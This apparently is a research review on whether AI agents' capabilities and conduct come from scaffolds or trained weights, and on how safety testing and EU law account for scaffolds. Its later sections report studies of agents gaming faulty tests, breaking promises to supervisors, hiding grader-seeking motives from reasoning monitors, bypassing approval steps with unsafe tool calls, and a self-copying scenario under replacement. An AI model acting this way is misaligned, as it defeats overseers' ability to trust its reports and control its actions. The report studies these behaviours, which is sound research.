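| Model | Tools only | Full scaffold |
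|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, before this training | 59.9 | 66.8 |
| 9 billion, trained on unaltered records from the full scaffold | 16.5 | 62.2 |
| 9 billion, trained with gradually weaker scaffolds | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| 35 billion, before this training | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| 35 billion, trained with gradually weaker scaffolds | 81.0 | 80.4 |

After the gradual training, the smaller model did as well with tools alone as with the full scaffold. The 35-billion-parameter model did not need the extra layers on this test even before the training, though on the second test they still raised its score by about 1.4 points. Part of the smaller model's improvement must come from imitating GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Each result comes from a single training run.

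Training on a scaffold's records does not automatically make the scaffold unnecessary. The performance of the model that learned from unaltered records collapsed when it lost the extra layers. It may have come to depend on them, but that can't fully explain the collapse, because a model trained the same way on records of runs with tools alone also did badly with tools alone, scoring 32.4. The training method itself seems to have hurt performance. Gai and colleagues point out that a model may also need to write out more reasoning steps to do the scaffold's work itself.

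A scaffold can even interfere with a model that has already learned from it. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model that learned to compare possible criminal charges while training in a scaffold that drafted and then checked its answers. When the researchers reattached the scaffold, it retrieved similar cases that clustered around obvious but wrong charges, and these replaced the model's own comparison.

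This kind of absorption also bears on whether scaffolds add capability. If a model has to be trained to check its own evidence, its weights did not reliably contain that habit before, so the scaffold was helping to supply it. After training, the model has the habit even in a minimal scaffold.

### The trend since 2024

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best-known figures on the trend. On SWE-bench, the Institute compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest agent, meaning the best model in the best scaffold outsiders had built for it. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate", which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. Until then, new models in the simple loop had not matched the previous generation's best agent. In the Institute's latest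 tests, the gap had begun to narrow.

The Institute itself doubts that this shows scaffolds becoming less effective. One alternative explanation is that models have little room left to improve on the benchmarks. In tests by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95 per cent of the ordinary tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so no scaffold could have added more than 5 points. Another is that engineers need time to adapt a scaffold to a new model. If models appear faster than scaffolds do, the gap will look small even if the eventual gain is as large as ever. The older gap may also have been inflated, because the top score among many entries on a public leaderboard is partly due to luck.

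In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided the delay problem by testing ten current models in the same seven scaffolds. Their 274 general tasks resemble office work, such as cleaning sales data and writing a report on it. Programs check each required part of the result and give partial credit. The rank correlation between a model's average score across the scaffolds and the standard deviation of its seven scores was −0.76, so models with higher averages tended to vary less. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, scored between 66.5 and 73.1, while Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest on average, scored between 25.9 and 65.1.

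Part of this correlation comes from how it is measured, because a few very low scores both lower a model's average and increase its spread. Qwen did very badly in two scaffolds, and without it the correlation is −0.67. Ranking all ten models by best score instead of average weakens the correlation to about −0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models.

The results also change if only complete work counts. The share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement varied by 9 points between scaffolds, and for both versions of GLM-5.3 it varied by 13.5. In one task, an agent collecting application documents overlooked a valid declaration, recorded it as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. Its files agreed with one another, so it found nothing wrong when it checked its work. The person who receives the work will notice such an omission, even though it barely lowers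 a partial score.

Each combination ran only once, so chance accounts for some of the 9 points. If reruns changed 13 per cent of outcomes, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, the highest and lowest scores among seven equally good scaffolds would still differ by about 4 points. The rest of the gap is probably real, but when Yao and colleagues tried to exploit it by picking a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, complete results on other tasks improved by less than 3 points over using the best single scaffold for all models. Starace also did not find that stronger models were less sensitive to the scaffold.

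### One plain session against elaborate scaffolds

These averages combine parts of a scaffold that training may affect very differently. A scaffold may impose a plan on the model, supply general tools and memory, and give it access to files and running programs.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) separated some of these parts in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They used MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions in which an agent builds a prediction system and earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. In the most restricted version, the model wrote a complete program from a description of the task and data, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error message. In the other version, the model worked in a coding session where it could freely inspect the data, run code and edit files. This change had the largest effect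 in the study. Both versions ran the model's code, so the benefit came from letting the model decide what to look at and try.

Adding plans helped much less. Brilliantov and colleagues chained coding sessions together over 24 hours and tried four rules for choosing which earlier solution to improve, if any. The biggest average difference between two rules was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 6.6. They then dropped the rules and ran the model in one long session. The scaffold offered a few tools, such as one for running jobs in the background, and prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped. The model won significantly more medals this way than under any of the four rules.

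Teams of agents did not help either. Across 14 competitions, the plain session won medals in 55.7 per cent of runs. The rate was 45.2 per cent when the session was encouraged to delegate work to other agents, 52.4 per cent when three sessions ran in parallel, and 33.3 per cent when the parallel sessions could also message one another.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the plain session with four published scaffolds, using the same models, hardware and time. None of the scaffolds did significantly better than the plain session with any frontier model. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5 per cent of competitions in the plain session and 47.1 per cent in the best of the other scaffolds. The smaller Gemma 4 31B did slightly better in MLEvolve, a scaffold that organises the model's search, than in the plain session, but the difference was within the margin of error. On a second benchmark, of open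 research problems, Kimi K3 did about equally well in the plain session and in the best of the other scaffolds.

The records of the runs suggest that strong models now make such plans themselves. They usually built one working system, tested many small changes to it and reused what they had already made. Towards the end they tried to gain a few more points with methods such as combining several predictors. Working this way produced a longer record, which had to be resent at every step. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one of the rivals, but renting the hardware for a day cost at least $24.

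Brilliantov and colleagues attribute the result to training on coding tasks, which they think now does the job of hand-built scaffolds. Their experiment can't confirm this, because Gemma differs from the frontier models in size and many other ways besides training. They also built the plain session themselves and may have tuned it better than the systems they compared it with, although they fixed faults in those systems' code.

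Other work suggests the same. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a simple loop with tools suited to each model family matched or beat developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, most of them on software tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested programs that automatically rewrite a scaffold to improve it. On new command-line tasks, the rewritten scaffolds raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.2 points, left GPT-5.4's unchanged and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026), which also improves scaffolds automatically, turned reasoning off in its tests because reasoning could hide gains from the scaffold.

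### Games where a plan still helps

The clearest counterexample comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Rodionov compared the better of two general scaffolds with one designed for these games. The specialised scaffold files observations by level and attempt, restarts lost games, and requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, but it supplies no rules or solutions. The general agent could have done all of this itself. The scores combine the share of levels completed with how few actions the agent needed compared with people.

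| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Gap (points) | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 53.2 | 18.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 71.1 | 18.8 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 92.2 | 14.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 97.9 | 6.9 | 76% |

As the model gets stronger, the specialised scaffold's advantage in points shrinks by more than half, but the share of the remaining distance to 100 that it removes nearly triples. A shrinking gap in points near the top of a scale is therefore poor evidence that scaffolds matter less. A better test would use harder games on which the strongest model still scores around 50.

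The specialised scaffold also used more computation than the general one, about 4.5 times as much in the first row and 1.5 times as much in the last, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, training had not yet taught the strongest model tested to reliably follow a useful procedure available to it, at least in unfamiliar games, and its score rose when software enforced the procedure.

### Tools, memory and access

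Training cannot put into the weights a file that somebody will write tomorrow or the result of a test that nobody has run. A scaffold that gives a model access to such information therefore provides an imported gain, which does not shrink as models improve and may well grow. In the experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues, the DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the coding session than their earlier preview versions did, perhaps because they had learned to use it better. The ReAct loop in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison already includes such access, so the convergence there concerns only what more elaborate scaffolds add.

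The need for memory depends on the length of the job relative to the context window. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that a 24-hour competition is long for a person but may not be long in tokens, because much of the time passes while programs run. Models with windows of a million tokens can often hold the whole record. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent could not shorten its record, and 11 of its 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks ended because the record outgrew the window. The model also failed most of these tasks in scaffolds that could shorten the record, so the missing feature had little effect on the results. A study that Liu and Han cite found that managing the context nearly doubled a small model's score in a much smaller window of 20,000 tokens.

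Agents need less external memory as context windows grow, but more as their jobs get longer. They now take on work that would occupy a person for a week, and an agent that works for months will outgrow any context window available today. It is hard to say whether context windows or the length of jobs will grow faster.

Some kinds of help are useful only to models strong enough to use them. In the Game of 24, for example, the same search helped GPT-4 far more than GPT-3.5. Rodionov found a hint that this is also true of experience. Agents solved seven practice mazes before the scored one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both reasoning settings, but it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at one setting and had mixed effects at the other. Better models may therefore gain more from memory even as they gain less from instructions.

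### Models that know only one scaffold

A model may do well in a plain loop because its developer trained it in one. If so, its poor results in an elaborate scaffold may come from a lack of training with that scaffold, which might help a model that had been trained in it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives an example from simple web tasks. A revised scaffold let the agent send several clicks at once, which slightly raised the highest achievable score. The existing model did worse with it, because its learned behaviour suited the old scaffold. After further training with the new scaffold, it did better than a model given the extra training with the old one.

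Nearly all scaffold comparisons that keep the weights fixed confound what a scaffold could contribute with how well it suits the model's current behavior. A feature that appears useless today might help once a developer trains a model with it.

The effect can be large for models with narrow training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the models they started from varied far less between scaffolds. *Orchard* (2026) found that some models trained in a single scaffold produced such badly formed tool requests in a new one that they could not be scored. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* describes a milder case. The tools changed along with the model during training, and removing them afterwards lowered the success rate by up to 7.7 points.

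Leading models seem to depend much less on their developers' own scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenAI's Codex ranked fifth or sixth of the seven scaffolds on general tasks with each of the three GPT-5.6 models, but it ranked first with two of them on 26 tasks involving images and other media.

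Models may score similarly across scaffolds partly because developers now vary the scaffold during training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can come to depend on one format for tool requests and make many more errors when the format changes. The developers therefore train KAT-Coder-V2.5 in several scaffolds with different formats, including some that cut or reorganise the record while the model works. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such variety strengthens the skills an agent needs to keep working when its scaffold changes. If this practice is common, similar scores partly show that developers have taught models to work in any reasonable scaffold, and these models may still need one.

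Some researchers train the scaffold and the model together, which can sharply reduce performance. *JoMoHa* (2026) examined a run on ALFWorld that alternated between improving the two. An earlier version of the model succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time without the learned scaffold and 78.5 per cent with it. A later version succeeded 48 per cent of the time without the scaffold and 31 per cent with it. The model and the scaffold had each adapted to a version of the other that then changed. Most of the damage was in the model's weights, so removing the scaffold could not undo it.

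When joint development works, the division of work between model and scaffold keeps changing. Guo and colleagues expect training to take over more planning, checking and recovery without making scaffolds disappear. Yang and colleagues describe a cycle in which stronger models allow more ambitious scaffolds, whose records then help train the next models. A particular scaffold may therefore lose its advantage within a generation or two, while the best current scaffold still helps on the hardest tasks.

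## Whether goals and harmful conduct come from the wrapper or the weights

Some agents can now do a week's work, but they are dangerous only if they also pursue harmful goals or are willing to break rules to reach harmless ones. That tendency could come from the scaffold, which gives the model a goal and keeps it working. It could also come from training, in which case the scaffold only lets the model act on it. Or it could arise when many agents interact, even if none of them would misbehave alone.

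All three can be true of the same agent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write an AI system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the weights, *S* the scaffold and *C* the setting, including the users and whoever supervises the system. A real incident shows only one combination of weights, scaffold and setting, so finding out which mattered requires further runs that change one at a time.

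The effect of *S* can also depend on *M*. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested a scaffold that instructed models to help users check their answers. It raised one model to the top score for helping users check answers and made no difference to another. Their test measured helpfulness, but the same problem affects research on harm. An experiment that changes only the scaffold can show that the scaffold matters for a given model, but it can't rule out that the weights matter too.

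### Goals in the prompt

A scaffold can make a model persistent with a few lines of code that prompt it to continue whenever it stops, as in the plain session built by Brilliantov and colleagues. The same code would keep a model working towards a harmful goal. But training can also make a model persistent, because agentic post-training rewards attempts that finish the task.

The wording of the goal also affects conduct. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 70.3 per cent when the prompt stated the agent's goal explicitly and 44.2 per cent when it only implied the goal. Adding utilitarian ethics to the prompt raised the rate to 98.7 per cent, while making the agent accountable for the outcome lowered it to 57.6 per cent. The prompt has a large effect, but the lowest of these rates is still high, so the prompt is probably not the only source of the misconduct.

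### Safety scores in four set-ups

If scaffolds generally made models less safe, scores on standard safety tests should fall. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on 2,617 test items in four set-ups and collected 62,808 records, 60,112 of them usable. The items tested for social bias, common misconceptions, flattery of the user's opinions, and refusing the wrong requests. Models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time when called directly, 75.1 per cent in a ReAct loop, and 75.0 per cent when a second call criticised the first answer.

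The fourth set-up, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the results. It lowered the figure to 68.6 per cent. Most items were multiple-choice, and the calls for the parts rarely included the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 items, four of five models regained between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, regained nothing.

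Question format could therefore explain much of the drop. In a separate experiment with 4,400 records, Gringras compared direct calls with a scaffold while keeping the format the same. Both gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 in multiple-choice form. In open-ended form, direct calls gave 843 out of 1,100 and the scaffold gave 837. But this scaffold included the whole question in every call, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary map-reduce is harmless once the format is fixed.

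The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. On the flattery items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold with a critic barely changed the overall average, but it cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

These results are good evidence that putting a model in a simple loop does not, on average, make its answers much more biased or flattering. They are little help in judging harmful agency, because the models were answering questions and breaking a rule would not have helped them. The ReAct loop offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and it called the model again only if the model used one of them. That happened in about a quarter of the runs, so most of the ReAct results come from a single call.

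### What models say and what agents do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers poorly predict what an agent built on it will do. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it will. A working agent would come across the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it copy itself. The agent can also take many more actions, gets feedback from each one, and may have a memory and a planning prompt that change how it reasons.

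Researchers who infer an agent's conduct from such answers assume that none of these differences matters much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and acknowledge that whether it holds is an open question. Some of their evidence, such as GPT-4's improvement on the Game of 24, concerns ability rather than conduct, but they also cite studies in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models usually refused in chat.

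In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a chat version and two versions with tools, one of which added pressure to comply. The scaffold only described the tools and had no planning or memory. A program flagged unsafe calls, such as one that entered "skip_approval" as the approval number. The five openly available models refused between 44 and 76 per cent of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, each made unsafe calls on between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat.

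The versions with tools also named particular tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. Wording does affect the rate. A safety reminder in the standing instructions cut it from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-14B. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) found that changing these instructions moved the share of safe tool use by 21 points in the least sensitive of six models and 57 points in the most sensitive. Sometimes a model refused in its text but carried out the forbidden action anyway, and 219 such cases remained even with safety reminders.

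Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 per cent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. This suggests that the models had learned to refuse in conversation, but that this only partly carried over to actions.

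When a questionnaire fails to predict an agent's conduct, the scaffold isn't necessarily the cause. If a job applicant passes an honesty test and later steals from the till, we wouldn't conclude that the till made the applicant dishonest. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the user supplied the harmful aim, the willingness to go along with it came from the weights, and the tools turned a bad answer into an action.

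### A tendency that grew during training

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that good conduct learned in safety training may not carry over when a model works in a scaffold, because much of that training compares short text answers. They cite an experiment in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Training inside one scaffold may not be enough either, because customers can use the model in others.

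Training can also create a bad disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to seek reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their work. This is hard to measure because a model that seeks reward usually behaves the same way as one that aims to do what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

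The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Both versions faced the same task, so the increase in the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points must come from changes in the weights.

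The experiment used versions of o3 without safety training, and the tendency grew on only some of the tasks tested. The result doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own, since the late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may try to please users in ordinary chat and think about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training. If so, a scaffold could bring out a disposition that training had created.

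### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to Claude Opus 4.1, working either alone or as a team of agents with different roles. The teams met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. One task was to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards against misinformation, while most teams relied only on a language model's predictions.

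The run records suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and ethical limits tended to disappear when nobody wrote them into the instructions for a part. In the consulting tasks, agents that raised ethical concerns were also ignored, and their colleagues then stopped emailing them.

The gap depended on the model as well as the team. On a scale from 0 to 1, it shrank with Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models. Changing the team's structure had little effect, so a better-trained model sometimes did more to close the gap.

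### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

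When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. The experiment did not randomly assign which agents saw a cheat, and some problems may have tempted more agents to cheat. Vaid's later experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44 to 96.

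The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No team, but a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
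| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

The weights were the same in every row, so the differences came from text that the scaffold gave the model. But much of the effect did not require a team. A single sentence about how acceptance works made nearly half of the lone agents cheat. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

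Interaction matters more for how far cheating spreads. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

The habit did not last once the scaffold cleared the cheat from the agents' context, whereas a disposition in the weights would have. In a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

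The weights still determined whether a model was open to this influence. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be very different on other kinds of tasks.

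### Reading an agent's goals

According to a 2023 argument, agents built from scaffolding are much safer than agents whose agency comes from training. A scaffold states the main goal in a prompt and passes smaller goals between calls in ordinary language, so people can read the agent's plans and read or rewrite its goals. Each call to the model also does too little to be much of an agent itself. By contrast, training that rewards success on long tasks selects for whatever works, and developers may not know what goals the model has acquired.

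By this argument, developers should train models to give honest, helpful answers to small questions and leave long-term goals to the scaffold. They should also avoid automatically searching for the scaffold that scores best on a fixed set of tasks, because the search could hide agency in the messages between calls. Developers have since gone against much of this advice. They reward models for finishing long tasks, and some use programs that rewrite scaffolds to raise scores.

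If a model has acquired goals in training, it may have reason to misstate them in text that people read. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 per cent of runs designed to test for this, but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of runs, then, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it. Punishing models for what they write can make this worse. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment that made a monitor of the model's reasoning part of its training reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to.

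The text is still useful because o3's reasoning often included an explicit reason for breaking its promise. The scaffold's contribution also remains easy to study, even when the model has had agentic post-training. Vaid could measure the effect of the sentence about acceptance by removing it and running the agents again, whereas Højmark and colleagues had to train two copies of the model to measure the effect of one belief about the grader.

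## How safety tests and laws count scaffolds

To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to give it a practice network, a scaffold with some tools, and a limit on how long it may keep trying. The result applies to the model with that scaffold and limit. Success shows that the weights can do the job under those conditions, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more tokens, so the score is only a lower bound on what people could do with the model.

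Testers try to raise this bound through elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions carefully written prompts and external tools among the many ways to do this.

### Which failures count against the model

METR (2024) recommended in its guidelines that testers use the best available scaffold when checking whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own. The scaffold should at least let the model write out its reasoning, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. Testers with several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions of a model should use the one that scores highest. A poor scaffold can easily lower the score. In an experiment with GPT-4, AutoGPT and a public version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent.

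METR also recommended some fine-tuning, because anyone who steals or downloads the weights can fine-tune them too. Testers improve the agent on practice tasks, then run it on a separate set and sort the remaining failures by cause. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the model submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. A small fix would remove these on almost any task, so testers correct them or count the run as a success.

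METR counts a failure as real if it has no obvious fix, as when an agent reasons badly about a difficult technical concept. The tester tries to reduce these failures on the practice tasks but leaves them in the final score. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task could cause failures on another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. The tester can correct these tradeoff failures in the final test, or try to fix them in practice and accept those that remain.

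This procedure credits the model with most elicited gains, but it can miss composed ones. The failures METR classes as real include some that a much better scaffold would prevent, such as losing essential information when a long record must fit into the context window. METR had not validated its categories and called its recommendations informed guesses. It also wanted testers to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, which a second team could check by trying to improve it.

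METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 suggests how much these choices matter. The model's estimated 50 per cent time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the first figure to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it could not verify, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model drastically.

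### How the budget changes the result

Even with a good scaffold, a test can't measure what a model would do with more tokens than the test allows. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens but improved only modestly beyond 5 million.

Newer models can use far more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured how leading models' scores on several sets of tasks changed as the token budget grew. About 8 per cent of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25 per cent. Results on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22 per cent with budgets of up to 5 million.

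AISI concludes that a model's capability is a curve of score against tokens used, not a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens with the same scaffold probably won't help, though a different scaffold still might.

A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. For cybersecurity and software, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power of the time the task takes a person, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

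Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the token budget. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80 per cent horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the previous year. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

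More computation does not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, which fits the evidence on error correction. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

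AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which spending more doesn't let a model solve harder tasks. Such tests can be expensive, so it is also trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. But a budget that only a government can afford today may be within many people's reach in a few years, so testers also have to allow for falling prices.

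### Margins for later improvements

Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. The buffer would allow for better scaffolds and other later enhancements.

METR (2024) built a similar margin into an example protocol for testing autonomous agents. The tester measures the agent's capability, adjusts the score for improvements that could follow, and compares the adjusted score with a danger threshold. METR sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take people. The first level covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Adding up the average success rates on all seven levels gives a total *L*, which converts to a horizon in hours:

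*H* = 4ᴸ / 60.

If an agent succeeds on 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two, *L* is 3.34 and the horizon *H* is about 1.7 hours. Adding one to *L* multiplies *H* by four. If the danger threshold were eight hours, a margin of one level would mean introducing protections when *H* reaches two hours.

The right margin depends on what the developer plans to do, so METR did not recommend a particular size. Before publishing the weights, for example, a developer has to consider what further training outsiders might add. METR did suggest one cautious rule, that a model with a horizon under an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then trained a successor with four times the compute. Today's leading agents have horizons far longer than an hour.

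For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated a margin from past progress. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of time horizons for this model. It then moved the starting date back 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using equally capable models internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too short to pose the dangers it was studying. By March, METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which suggests that a margin designed as a worst case may be used up within months.

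To choose a margin specifically for scaffolds, a tester would need to know how fast scaffolds and other enhancements improve. Eli and Joel, who researched this question for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed.

### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and become part of many products. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

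The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it usually has an interface. In this report's terms, the underlying model falls under the rules for models, and adding a scaffold normally produces a system.

The amount of computation used to train a model largely determines whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models.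 The tokens an agent uses while working for a customer do not count toward either threshold, because both measure training computation.

Scaffolds can still affect how a model is classified. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises the developer to include in that argument any information that bears on capability, such as the tools it expects the model to use.

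Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. All except some open-source providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

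### What the Code of Practice requires of testers

A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems. But it asks the models' providers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when the model runs.

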